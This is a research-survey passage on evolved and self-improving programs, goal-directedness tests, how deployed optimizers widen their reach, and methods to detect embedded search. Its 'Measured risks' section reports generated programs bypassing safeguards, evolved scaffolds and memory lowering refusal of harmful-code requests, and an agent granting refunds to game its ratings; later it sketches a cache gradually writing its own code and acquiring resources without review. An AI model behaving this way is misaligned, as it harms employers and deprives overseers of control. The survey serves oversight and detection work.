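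In one run that evolved a program for filtering noisy signals, progress stalled under a standard strategy that keeps a diverse set of good programs. Progress resumed under a strategy that chose parents for their different strengths, such as smoothness or a quick response.

With 100 iterations per task, EvoX reached a median score of 75.5 on 172 competitive programming problems, compared with 56.2 for the best of the other open systems. On circle packing the difference was tiny, 2.636 against AlphaEvolve's published 2.635. The limit of 100 iterations applies only to solutions and doesn't include the calls that write new strategies.

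*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to machine learning research. A Claude Opus 4.7 agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and measures how well it predicts text. The simplest version keeps an edit only if it beats the current best. The others maintain a population and choose parents from it, and in one of them the agent can also rewrite the program that chooses the parents. All versions used the same training budget, data and evaluator. After 100 experiments, every population-based version had beaten the simplest one. The self-rewriting version pulled ahead after about 25 experiments and finished with the best result.

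*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The outer search and the evolved program are then no longer separate pieces of code, and the evaluator may be the only part that people still control.

### Measured risks

Zelikman et al. and Zhang et al. each found that some generated programs bypassed a safeguard or a check. Most of the measured risks, however, are less dramatic and come from improvements that work as intended on the tasks used for selection.

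Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such side effects in four things that a self-improving agent can change: its workflow, its tools, its memory and the weights of its model. For workflow, the closest of the four to program evolution, they used AFlow to evolve a scaffold for 20 iterations on ordinary coding exercises, with the model Qwen2.5-72B. They then gave the starting and evolved scaffolds a set of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

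The evolved scaffold asked the model for three independent answers and then had it choose among them. Neither step looked dangerous, but Shao and colleagues found that the second tended to favor more detailed answers, which are often more harmful when the request is harmful.

If each attempt has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the scaffold returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, this effect would lower the refusal rate to 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent. That is close to the measured 5.6 percent, but the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely when they answer the same request. If this explanation is right, any scaffold that picks the most complete of several answers would have a similar effect, including one written by a person. Adding a safety instruction to the choosing step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 percent.

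Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write, using 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a known type of security flaw. The first task in a pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was a similar task in which a carelessly written tool would be unsafe. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks, ranging from 56 to 76 percent. The tasks were designed to expose flaws, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

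Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3 percent of the time. Explicitly instructing it to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69 percent.

Memory can change an agent's behavior even when its code and model stay the same. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving summaries of the strategies that worked. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent without them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Instructing the agent to treat the summaries only as references raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

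Shao and colleagues ran an agent in a simulated customer-service job and tested it every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before the drop, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to offer refunds in order to get high ratings.

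## How far a deployed program's optimization can reach

The annealing loop for five circles and the customer-service agent that gave refunds for high ratings both optimize while they run. The loop only moves points in a computer's memory, but the agent learned to raise its ratings at its employer's expense. To judge how far such a program's optimization can reach, a developer needs to know whether the program pursues a goal in any useful sense and whether deploying it starts a new optimization with no fixed end.

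### Five tests of one annealing loop

Researchers disagree about what makes a system goal-directed, and their criteria give different verdicts on the same loop.

The loop is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it compares candidates by an objective in its own code. It would still be an optimizer if nobody ever used its output. They assume that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, but leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

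*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. In selection, a process can try any candidate, evaluate it, and try another, and only the final choice matters. Simulated annealing is the standard example. In control, a system takes a single path through the world and can't undo its choices, like a heat-seeking missile. A thermostat is also a controller, although it compares no alternatives. A chess program combines the two, because it selects among imagined moves to control a real game. The annealing loop only selects, so a bad trial takes a few microseconds and has no other effect.

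In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at whole physical systems instead of programs. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, even after a disturbance. Flint's example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate during the run, the next steps correct the error, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer.

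The annealing loop passes this test within limits. If someone scrambles `centres` early in the run, the loop still reaches a good arrangement. If they scramble `best`, the next comparison replaces it. Near the end of the run, when the temperature is almost zero, scrambling both can leave the loop stuck in a poor arrangement. The loop also does nothing to protect the computer it runs on, so it cannot recover if someone switches the machine off. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree, and the loop is robust only to changes in a few variables.

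*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a workshop cuts discs from square sheets at the coordinates the loop prints, and a new batch of sheets has a damaged corner. The loop prints the same coordinates because `radius` still describes a perfect square, so it doesn't meet the definition. If someone edits `radius` to exclude the corner, the loop finds a different arrangement. Whether the loop is an agent therefore depends on whether `radius` counts as part of the program or part of its world.

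Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, the outer search would have selected a different program if the evaluator had used damaged sheets, so the search and the evolved program together pass the test even when the program alone fails it.

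The fifth test uses only behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their model gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility),

where β stands for the system's competence and the observer picks the value that predicts best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

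Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is ln 2, which predicts the 80 percent exactly. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

Suppose a program must choose one of 1,000 arrangements of the circles, and only one has the largest radius. If the annealing loop always finds it, it scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The program that prints a stored answer gets the same score, because the measure doesn't depend on how a program reaches its choice.

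MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's score is zero for any variable it cannot influence. If nobody uses the coordinates, the loop cannot affect how much material the workshop wastes, so its score for waste is zero. Once the workshop cuts along them, that score can be positive, though the loop's code has not changed. A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal, because the observer may have measured the wrong variable.

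| Test | Annealing loop | Stored answer | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches internally by an explicit objective | Yes | No | No |
| Selection or control | Selection | Neither | Control |
| Returns to a target after a disturbance | Yes, within the computer | No | Yes, together with the heater and room |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | Only if someone edits `radius` | No | No |
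| A goal predicts its behavior | Yes, a large radius | Yes, a large radius | Yes, a steady temperature |

The verdicts differ because the tests examine different things: the code, the physical system, the response to a changed world, and the record of past choices. Under any of these tests, the loop has no goal beyond placing five points unless someone connects its output to something else. As a commenter on Demski's post pointed out, this is because a search works within the system's own model of the world. If the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing outside the system.

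The thermostat is the reverse case, since it has no search but controls the temperature of a real room. Demski thinks controllers start to resemble agents well before they contain a search. A developer who looks only for search loops could therefore miss a program with considerable influence on the world.

### What widens a program's reach

Deployment does not normally restart the outer search. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in July 2026 that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve. One customer, the software company JetBrains, described its engineers as still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*. Under this arrangement, the outer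 search has ended by the time the program goes into use, and only the search inside the program continues. Five features determine how far this inner search can go.

How far a program's optimization reaches depends largely on whether its candidates are objects in memory or actions in the world. The annealing loop tries 100,000 arrangements and outputs one, so people can check the result before using it. A program that tests its options on real customers or machines affects them before anyone sees the results. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world.

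Feedback from the live environment lets a program respond to what happens instead of what its developers expected. This can correct a wrong assumption, but it can also reveal a shortcut. The customer-service agent could connect refunds with high ratings only because it received the ratings. Live trials can also make performance worse while they run. Suppose a cache handles a million requests an hour and 10 percent of them miss its fast storage. If it tries a new setting for an hour and the miss rate rises to 12 percent, 20,000 more requests are slow.

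A program that saves state between runs can effectively search for longer than its time limit allows. If the circle program saves its best arrangement and starts from it next time, a thousand one-second runs can work like one long search. Saved state can also spread an error. If one run finds and saves a plan that exploits a bug in a simulator, every later run starts from that plan, which would otherwise have been lost when the run ended.

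The program may also be able to enlarge its search space. The annealing loop can move its five points but cannot add a sixth, change the square or open a file. A program that asks a language model for code and runs the reply can try anything the model can write and the computer permits.

Finally, some programs can obtain more computation or other resources. This would help little with the five circles, because no arrangement can exceed a radius of 0.2071. But more memory nearly always helps a cache scored on the share of requests it misses. If the program could set its own memory allocation without a penalty, the best setting would usually be the largest one available. Kenton and colleagues mention the concern that competent goal-directed systems may acquire resources because resources are useful for many goals. In the cache, this would follow from minimizing the miss rate with memory allocation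 as an added setting.

### Evolved code that adapts in service

Several research groups have evolved code for compilers, caches, networks and databases. These programs respond to changing conditions, but people and the outer search determined most of their behavior before deployment.

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. It also decides whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's body, which is called inlining. Inlining can make the program larger, or smaller if it lets the compiler delete other code. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rule for when to inline in LLVM, a widely used compiler. AlphaEvolve's language model wrote the rule's logic but left its constants unset, and a separate tuning program tried ten sets of constants for each version.

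With this tuning, the search took about five hours to find a rule that made Google's test program more than 5 percent smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. The new rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in the human-written standard rule, which also has to serve other purposes. The new rule's logic and constants do not change after the search ends. When the compiler runs, it applies the rule to the code around each call to decide whether to inline the call, with no information about how large the finished program will be. The compiler checks whether inlining is legal before it applies the rule, so a bad decision can waste space but cannot make the output incorrect.

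Chen and colleagues tested the rule on four successive monthly versions of the same application. It reduced the application's size by 5.75 to 5.95 percent each time, slightly more than a neural network that Google already used for the task. A fixed rule can therefore stay useful for at least a few months as the software it is applied to changes. In another compiler task, deciding the order in which values compete for the processor's fast storage, evolution produced a rule that adapts to nothing and gives every value the same priority. It came within 0.15 percent of the human-written rule's performance.

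Caches depend more on recent events. A cache keeps copies of items that users are likely to request again, and must discard something when it is full. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, evolved functions that give each item a priority, and fixed code discards the item with the lowest priority. One of these functions adds 20 points for each time users have requested an item, and subtracts points for age and size. It also checks whether the cache recently discarded the item. If so, the item gains 15 points for each request it had received before then, and a few more for its age at that time. Otherwise, it loses 40 points.

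Suppose two items have just entered the cache and differ only in that the cache recently discarded one of them after four requests. The previously discarded item gains at least 60 points and the other loses 40, a difference equivalent to about five requests. The rule thus responds to a past decision that seems to have been a mistake. It also compares each item with the current contents of the cache, so an item can lose its bonus for being small when smaller ones arrive. But the numbers 20, 15 and 40 never change, however many mistakes the cache makes.

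Dwivedula and colleagues evolved this function on a recording of one machine's requests. In simulation, it matched or beat all 14 standard rules on that recording and beat all of them on 48 percent of the 105 recordings in the collection. On the others, at least one standard rule did as well or better, and the function cannot detect this and switch.

They also evolved rules for congestion control, which limits how much data a computer sends before waiting for confirmation that earlier data arrived. Each rule uses measurements from the last ten round trips to set a new limit, which then affects the delays in later measurements. This is control in Demski's sense, and it needs no search. The Linux kernel's built-in verifier accepted 63 of 100 evolved rules at first, and 19 more after the error messages were fed back to the language model. The verifier can keep unsafe code out of the kernel,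 but it doesn't check how well a rule controls traffic. On an emulated connection, the accepted rules used anywhere from 23 to 98 percent of the capacity.

The most adaptive example is a policy for renting cloud computers, which Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved in *Barbarians at the Gate* using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot machines, at a discount of 60 to 90 percent, but can take them back at any moment. The policy decides when a customer with a deadline should use spot machines, when to pay full price and when to wait.

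The best earlier policy compares a job's progress with a steady schedule and takes any available spot machine when the job is behind. It can get stuck in a series of short rentals because each switch takes setup time. The evolved policy records recent availability, classifies the supply as stable, moderate or unstable, and adjusts its safety margin to match. If enough time remains, it may skip a spot machine that it is likely to lose soon. In simulations it saved an average of 7 percent more than the earlier policy, and up to 16.7 percent more on individual recordings, while meeting every deadline.

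This policy chooses actions in the world and records what happened, but evolution fixed its three categories and how it responds to each. Cheng and colleagues also evolved a version for several regions. It looks for cheaper machines elsewhere when a job has time to spare, and stops exploring as the deadline approaches. People had to define the set of regions, so the policy can explore them but cannot add to them.

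Another of Cheng and colleagues' programs does run a search while in use. It orders a batch of database transactions to reduce the time they spend waiting for one another. It starts from a sorted list, tries each transaction in every position, and keeps the best changes until nothing improves. Then it tries 500 random swaps and ten random orders. All these orders exist only in memory, and the program starts over with each batch. The researchers designed this version for databases that receive the whole batch in advance.

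Evolution can also produce a rule that adapts without search. Large language models often divide their work among many specialized parts, called experts, and a server has to spread these over its processors as demand changes. The starting program looked for the least busy processor for each expert and took 540 milliseconds. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and deals them out to the processors in a zigzag, so that heavy and light ones end up together. It takes 3.7 milliseconds and balances the load about as well. The server can rerun it when demand changes to reassign the experts, using the same zigzag rule each time.

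Most of this evidence comes from simulations and recorded workloads. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had improved the rules that Google's database system, Spanner, uses to reorganize stored data. The change reduced the data written for each request by 20 percent. This shows that evolved rules work in a large system, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe how the rules respond to live conditions, so the result doesn't show that they keep learning there.

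### Comparing the reach of different programs

The table rates the evolved programs by the five features. It also includes one hypothetical case, a cache that adjusts its own weights during use, because the evolved cache function comes close to doing this but doesn't.

| Program | What it chooses among | Live feedback | Memory between runs | Can it extend its options? | Can it get more computation? | Reach |
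|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a Ramsey graph, run once | Graphs in memory | None | None | No | No | Very low |
| Borg scheduling formula | Machines for a real job | Free capacity | None | No | No | Low |
| Evolved inlining rule | Yes or no for each call | None | None | No | No | Low |
| Evolved cache function | Items in a real cache | Requests and removals | Recent removals | No | No | Low to moderate |
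| Cache that adjusts its own weights | Items and weights | Share of requests missed | Weights and results | Only by changing the weights | No | Moderate |
| Scaffold with lasting memory | Text, code and commands | Results and ratings | Notes on earlier tasks | Yes | More model calls, up to a limit | High |

A program with low reach can still be important. The Borg formula affects jobs throughout Google's data centers, and a bad version could waste a lot of capacity. But it can affect them only by ranking machines, and it always gives the same ranking for the same inputs. The Ramsey search does far more optimization but has less reach, because people can check the graph it produces before they use it.

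The features also reinforce one another. Memory alone might only save the annealing loop some time, but a scaffold that combines memory with live feedback and the ability to write code can discover something on one task, turn it into a tool and use it on the next.

### Ordinary software or an unplanned agent

One view is that a program running a bounded search over internal objects is ordinary software. Route planners, compilers and databases searched through options long before language models wrote any of their code. Nobody would call the transaction scheduler an agent if a person had written it. Producing a program by selection can leave it pseudo-aligned, with the wrong objective, but doesn't give it any more access to the world.

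The evolved programs above support this view. Each works through an interface that people designed, and none rewrites its own logic in use. The inlining rule kept working for months without changes, and the cache function kept its weights even on recordings where other rules did better. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the engineers and the outer search still do most of the adapting to a changed world, and they can produce a new rule when the old one fails.

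The opposing view starts from the fact that engineers change software after they deploy it. Suppose a company uses the evolved cache function and then makes a series of improvements:

1. The cache adjusts its weights every hour to reduce the share of requests it misses.
2. It saves the best weights, so that it does not have to learn them again after a restart.
3. When performance drops, it asks a language model for a new priority function and tests it on yesterday's requests.
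4. It installs the winner without waiting for an engineer, because the tests have been reliable.
5. It can rent more memory when traffic is heavy.

Each step saves work and seems reasonable. After the fifth step, the system acts on the world, measures the results, stores them, writes its own code and acquires resources. Nobody decided to build such a system, and the original review covered only the priority function.

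The system would also be much better able to pursue a flawed objective. Dwivedula and colleagues scored their functions by the share of requests missed, so a missed film counts the same as a missed icon. A cache optimized for this score may fill itself with small items and fetch large ones repeatedly, which could overload the network. With fixed weights, the damage is limited to what the original function can cause. A system that rewrites the function would keep searching for ways to reduce misses by favoring small items even more.

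Dwivedula and colleagues suggest something close to the third step, in which the monitoring tools that detect a change in workload could automatically start a new evolutionary search. The old rule would stay in use until a better one was ready, and over time the system would build a library of rules to choose from. They assume that such a trigger exists and test only whether the search can produce good rules. Cost would be no obstacle, since eight searches for cache functions used about $7 of language model calls.

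Triggering the search automatically would change the result of the causal test. When people trigger it, the cache adapts to a new kind of workload only because engineers notice the problem and start a search. If software does both, the deployed system adapts without them. The adaptive process is no more intelligent than before, but people no longer have a point at which to decide whether to continue.

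Defenders of the first view can reply that such a cache would still choose only among priority functions, and that a fixed test would still score them. This reply is strong if the functions can only return a number. It is weaker if they can open network connections or change the test, and it does not apply to a general scaffold, which can choose any command it has permission to run.

The evidence for gradual extension comes mostly from such scaffolds. Some already rewrite their own tools during a task, and the customer-service agent changed its behavior through memory while its code and model stayed the same. But these systems had broad abilities from the start, so they show what the features can do together without showing that a narrow program will acquire them one at a time. For caches, compilers and databases, each step is technically feasible, but none of those described above rewrites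 itself in service. Novikov and colleagues predict that the next breakthroughs will come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

The two views are compatible if they apply to different stages of a program's life. The first describes the evolved programs as the researchers tested them, and the second describes what could happen after a series of upgrades. Reviewing the original code is not enough to tell which view applies a year later, because the most important features may be in the code, permissions and storage that engineers have since added around it.

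## How embedded search can be detected

A reviewer of an evolved program has to find out whether it searches and, separately, whether its search is risky. The annealing loop for five circles is easy to recognize as a search, and it is harmless. The delivery program that minimizes distance is just as easy to recognize, but its loop looks the same whether or not distance is the right thing to minimize. A program can also do harm without searching; for example, a bad rule for congestion control can waste most of a network connection. Most of the methods below only detect search, although they also help a reviewer find the objective and permissions that matter for judging its risk.

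### Signs in the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. Here is the circle-packing loop again, written as a Python function:

```
 1  import math, random
 2
 3  def pack(centres, moves):
 4      current = best = centres
 5      for k in range(moves):
 6          T = 0.01 * (1 - k / moves)
 7          trial = nudge(current)
 8          change = radius(trial) - radius(current)
 9          if change > 0 or random.random() < math.exp(change / T):
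10              current = trial
11          if radius(current) > radius(best):
12              best = current
13      return best
```

The clearest sign of embedded search is a loop that proposes a candidate (line 7), scores it (line 8) and keeps the best so far (lines 11 and 12). Line 9 compares a random number with an exponential to decide whether to accept a worse candidate, which is typical of simulated annealing. Random numbers alone are weak evidence of search, since many programs use them to shuffle data or draw a sample.

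A tool can detect search by tracing how data moves through the program. In this function, `trial` goes into `radius`, the result decides whether line 10 runs, and line 10 determines where the next trial starts. This feedback from score to next candidate remains when the names change, while a tool that looks for words such as `best` or `trial` fails.

Two other signs may take up only one line each:

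```
result = scipy.optimize.minimize(overlap, centres)
exec(model("Write a program that packs five circles in a square"))
```

The first line passes the objective `overlap` to a solver in SciPy, a scientific software library. The search loop is inside the library, so a tool that reads only the evolved file will not find the loop, but it can check for the solver's name. The second line prompts a language model for code and runs what it returns. That code may contain a search, a formula or a stored answer, and may be different the next time the line runs. Static analysis can only establish that the program could run a search there.

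### Misses and false alarms

The same search can take a form that has none of these signs:

```
def improve(centres, left):
    better = max(centres, nudge(centres), key=radius)
    return better if left == 0 else improve(better, left - 1)
```

This function is a local search, although it calls itself instead of using a loop and uses `max` instead of an explicit comparison of scores. A search can also be spread across several functions or runs. For example, a program might test one new arrangement per run and save the better one to a file. Its code then contains a single comparison, and people or other software repeat the search by running the program again.

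Ordinary code can resemble search and cause false alarms. Sorting programs repeatedly compare and move items. Bisection computes the square root of 2 by starting with the interval from 1 to 2, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the root, although there is only one right answer. Even a loop that finds the largest number in a list technically ranks candidates by an objective. A reviewer therefore has to decide in advance how much search is worth reporting, for instance by ignoring loops that only pick from a short, fixed list.

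*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) shows that the form of code can be misleading about what the code does. A standard measure of code structure gave the highest possible similarity, 1.00, to two route planners that differ by one word, although one always goes to the nearest unvisited city and the other to the farthest. The same measure gave only 0.67 to two versions of bubble sort, one with loops and one with recursion, although both go through the same steps.

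### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better tools can reduce these errors, but no tool can eliminate them for every possible program. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, is the best-known result of this kind. It shows that if some programs have a given property of input–output behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it always returns a valid packing.

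Whether a program searches depends on how it computes its output. A stored answer and a search can produce the same output, so Rice's theorem does not directly apply, but a similar argument does. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a program ever calls `radius`. Take any program `a` that never calls it, and build a new program that runs `a` to the end and then runs `pack`, which calls `radius`. The new program calls `radius` if and only if `a` stops. The tool could therefore always decide whether `a` stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

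*Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) proves limits on detecting a broad class of properties that concern how programs compute, such as how their running time grows with the input. Any check for one of these properties that always finishes and never misses a program that has it must wrongly flag infinitely many others. The paper does not discuss search, but a search detector must likewise miss some programs, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer.

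Useful checks are still possible despite these results. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not rule out settling the question for a particular one. Questions with a fixed limit are also decidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. Similarly, a reviewer can run an evolved program on one input for 100 seconds and count whether it calls `radius` more than ten times. In practice, though, most programs have far too many inputs to try them all.

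A check can also answer "unknown". Abstract interpretation, a common method of program analysis, replaces a program's exact behavior with an approximation that a tool can always compute, as *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) explains. A simple search checker could work along these lines:

- It answers "no" if the code has no loops, never calls itself, and calls only known arithmetic functions.
- It answers "yes" if every run must reach a call to a known solver.
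- It answers "unknown" in all other cases.

The Borg scheduling formula would get a "no", which is correct for the formula but not for the scheduler, which uses the formula to rank machines. Most evolved programs of several hundred lines would get "unknown", so a reviewer would need another method for those.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can read code that fits no fixed pattern and describe what it does. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, using more than 70,000 Java methods (short functions) from open-source projects. They asked three models from 2024 whether each method implemented a given algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. With a simple prompt, the models found 80 to 92 percent of the real implementations, but 33 to 41 percent of the methods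 they flagged counted as false alarms. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the dataset's labels were incomplete.

Including two correct examples in the prompt helped all three models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was much slower and never beat the best set of examples. Neumüller and colleagues also used static patterns to filter out unlikely methods before calling a model. One set required only the main features of each algorithm, such as nested loops with array access for bubble sort. It removed 97 percent of the methods, including 99 of the 1,041 real implementations, and raised the models' precision, the share of detections that were correct, by 9 to 21 percentage points.

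A more detailed set of patterns gave the best overall results but missed 218 of about 280 binary searches, probably because it did not cover one common way of writing them. A filter that is too strict can therefore keep a whole family of programs from reaching the model that follows it.

Neumüller and colleagues then replaced all the names in the code with random ones. The share of real implementations that the models found changed by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and precision rose by 5 to 17 points. The researchers suggest that misleading names had been causing false alarms. Evolved code also contains misleading names and comments, so it makes sense to remove both before asking a model whether a program searches.

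Recognizing a textbook algorithm in one method is easier than recognizing an unfamiliar search spread over a whole file, but current models are much better at reading code than those of 2024. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how accurate such labels would be for evolved programs today.

Pelleriti and colleagues checked the labels that the model deepseek-chat had given to the edits in EvoTrace. The paper's first author labeled 200 edits from three runs without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5 percent of the edits. This is a strict test, because an edit can have several labels and any difference counts as a mismatch.

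Their other main measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Pelleriti and colleagues found an average κ of 0.77 over the nine labels, which they describe as substantial agreement. Two people would get the same κ if they agreed on 90 percent of cases and would be expected to agree on 56.5 percent by chance, since 0.335/0.435 is 0.77. One label, for adding or removing a software library, failed this check. A plain text search can replace it because it can list every library that a file loads.

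These figures measure agreement about edits in three of the 121 runs. They do not measure how often a model would correctly judge whether a whole program performs search.

Nagda and colleagues checked Gemini 3's summaries of 33 Ramsey programs but do not report how many errors they found. Gemini's four groups of programs overlap, and the program for R(3, 6) is in three of them. Checking a summary takes less work than writing one, but a reviewer who starts from a summary may overlook what it leaves out. Asking the model to cite the lines that propose, score and keep candidates makes its answer easier to check.

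### Running the program

Dynamic analysis runs a program and observes what it does. The most direct test is to count how often the program evaluates its objective. A reviewer replaces `radius` with a version that increments a counter before doing the usual calculation. The `pack` function calls `radius` four times per move, or 400,000 times in 100,000 moves, while a program that prints a stored answer never calls it.

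The reviewer can also vary the time limit, as when measuring a performance profile. Suppose the normal limit is one second, `pack` makes 100,000 moves per second, and the reviewer sets `moves` to fit the limit. The table compares `pack` with the grid rule and the stored answer for five circles, using illustrative radii for the annealer.

| Test | Grid rule (constructor) | Stored answer (lookup table) | Annealer |
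|---|---|---|---|
| Radius at 0.1 times the limit | 0.1667 | 0.2071 | 0.198 |
| Radius at the normal limit | 0.1667 | 0.2071 | 0.206 |
| Radius at 10 times the limit | 0.1667 | 0.2071 | 0.2071 |
| Calls to `radius` at 0.1 times the limit | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Calls at the normal limit | 0 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Calls at 10 times the limit | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 |
| Effect of a new random seed | None | None | Slightly different centres |

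The counts are more informative than the radii. On an easier task, the annealer might reach the best radius within 0.1 seconds, and its scores would then be as flat as those of the stored answer. A search with a fixed number of moves would also give flat scores, because it does not use the extra time. Conversely, a program can score better when given more time without searching, for example by computing an integral in smaller steps.

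Changing the random seed reveals whether a program uses random numbers. This test misses deterministic searches, such as gradient descent from a fixed starting point, and it flags programs that only shuffle their input. It is still worth running several seeds at each time limit, because otherwise a lucky run can look like an effect of extra time.

Removing the suspected loop shows how much it contributes. Setting `moves` to 0 skips the loop, so `pack` returns its starting arrangement. If the score falls from 0.206 to 0.12, the search accounts for the difference. If the score stays almost the same, the starting arrangement was already good, perhaps because an earlier program had found it. EvoReplay, the software that Pelleriti and colleagues published with EvoTrace, can remove parts of a recorded program and score what remains with the original evaluator.

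Replacing the objective is a stronger test. If the reviewer changes `radius` to return the negative of the true value, the annealer makes the circles as small as it can, while the outputs of the grid rule and the stored answer stay the same. The reviewer can then confirm that the program searches and identify what it searches for, which they need to know to judge the risk.

### Following the candidates

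Counting calls shows how much a program evaluates but not how it chooses what to evaluate next. For that, a reviewer can record every candidate in order. Zhang and Lu built a method called BehaveSim on such records. It lines up the sequences of intermediate solutions from two programs, allowing one to move faster than the other, and adds up the distances between matched solutions. The similarity is

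1 − (total distance / length of the shorter sequence).

Suppose that solutions are numbers from 0 to 1 and one program goes through 0, 0.5, 1. A second program that goes through 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 has a similarity of 1 to the first, because repeating a value adds no distance. A third goes through 0, 1, 1. The first program's 0.5 is 0.5 away from the nearest value in the third, so the total distance is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

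BehaveSim correctly gave the two versions of bubble sort a similarity of 1.00. It also exposed a route planner whose code appeared to weigh future options but which simply went to the nearest unvisited city, because a bug set the values of all those options to zero.

For a randomized program, Zhang and Lu suggest either fixing the seed, which takes little computation but can bias the comparison, or sampling many possible solutions at each step, which takes more. The method applies only to programs that build or improve a solution in steps. It can show that an unfamiliar program behaves like a known annealer, but a sequence of solutions alone is not evidence of search, since sorting programs produce one too.

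van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, recorded every point that evolved optimizers evaluated on ten standard test functions. From these records they computed how often a program improved on its best result, how long it went without improving, and how much of its time it spent near the best point so far. The better optimizers tended to take small steps and stay close to their best results.

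Such measures can help separate guided search from blind sampling. Among 10,000 independent random guesses, only about 10 on average set a new best. A program that sets hundreds of new bests in the same number of guesses is almost certainly using earlier results to choose later candidates. Van Stein and colleagues studied only programs they already knew were optimizers, so their work does not show how reliably these measures would detect a search.

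### Searches that start only on some inputs

All these dynamic tests fail if the search never starts during testing. For example, a program might store the best arrangements for up to 50 circles and run `pack` only for larger numbers. This design is sensible because looking up a known answer is faster than finding it again. A reviewer who tests the program on 5, 20 and 50 circles will see no calls to `radius` and no effect from the time limit or the seed.

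Random testing can detect embedded search if the search starts often enough. If it starts on a share p of the inputs, N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/1,000, a thousand tests miss it about 37 percent of the time and 3,000 tests about 5 percent. This holds only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use. If a program searches only when given more than 50 circles, and no test has that many, even a million tests will miss the search.

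In this example, a coverage tool, which records the lines that ran, would show that `pack` never ran. The reviewer could then read the function or choose an input that triggers it. The tool helps less when the same lines do different things on different inputs, as with a loop that runs once in every test and a million times in use.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to start with tests that need few resources and use their results to direct the more demanding ones. No published study has tested the following sequence as a whole.

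1. Collect the complete program, including the skeleton, the libraries, any saved files and the code that calls it.
2. List every solver, every call to a language model, and every command that runs generated code, opens a file or uses the network.
3. Run a static check for feedback from scores to candidates, covering functions that call themselves as well as loops.
4. Remove names and comments, and ask a language model to point out any search and cite the lines.
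5. Run the program with counters and a coverage tool, using several time limits, several seeds and inputs like those expected in use.
6. Remove each suspected search or replace its objective, and run the program again.
7. Compare the inner objective with the intended one, and check what the program can change outside its own memory.

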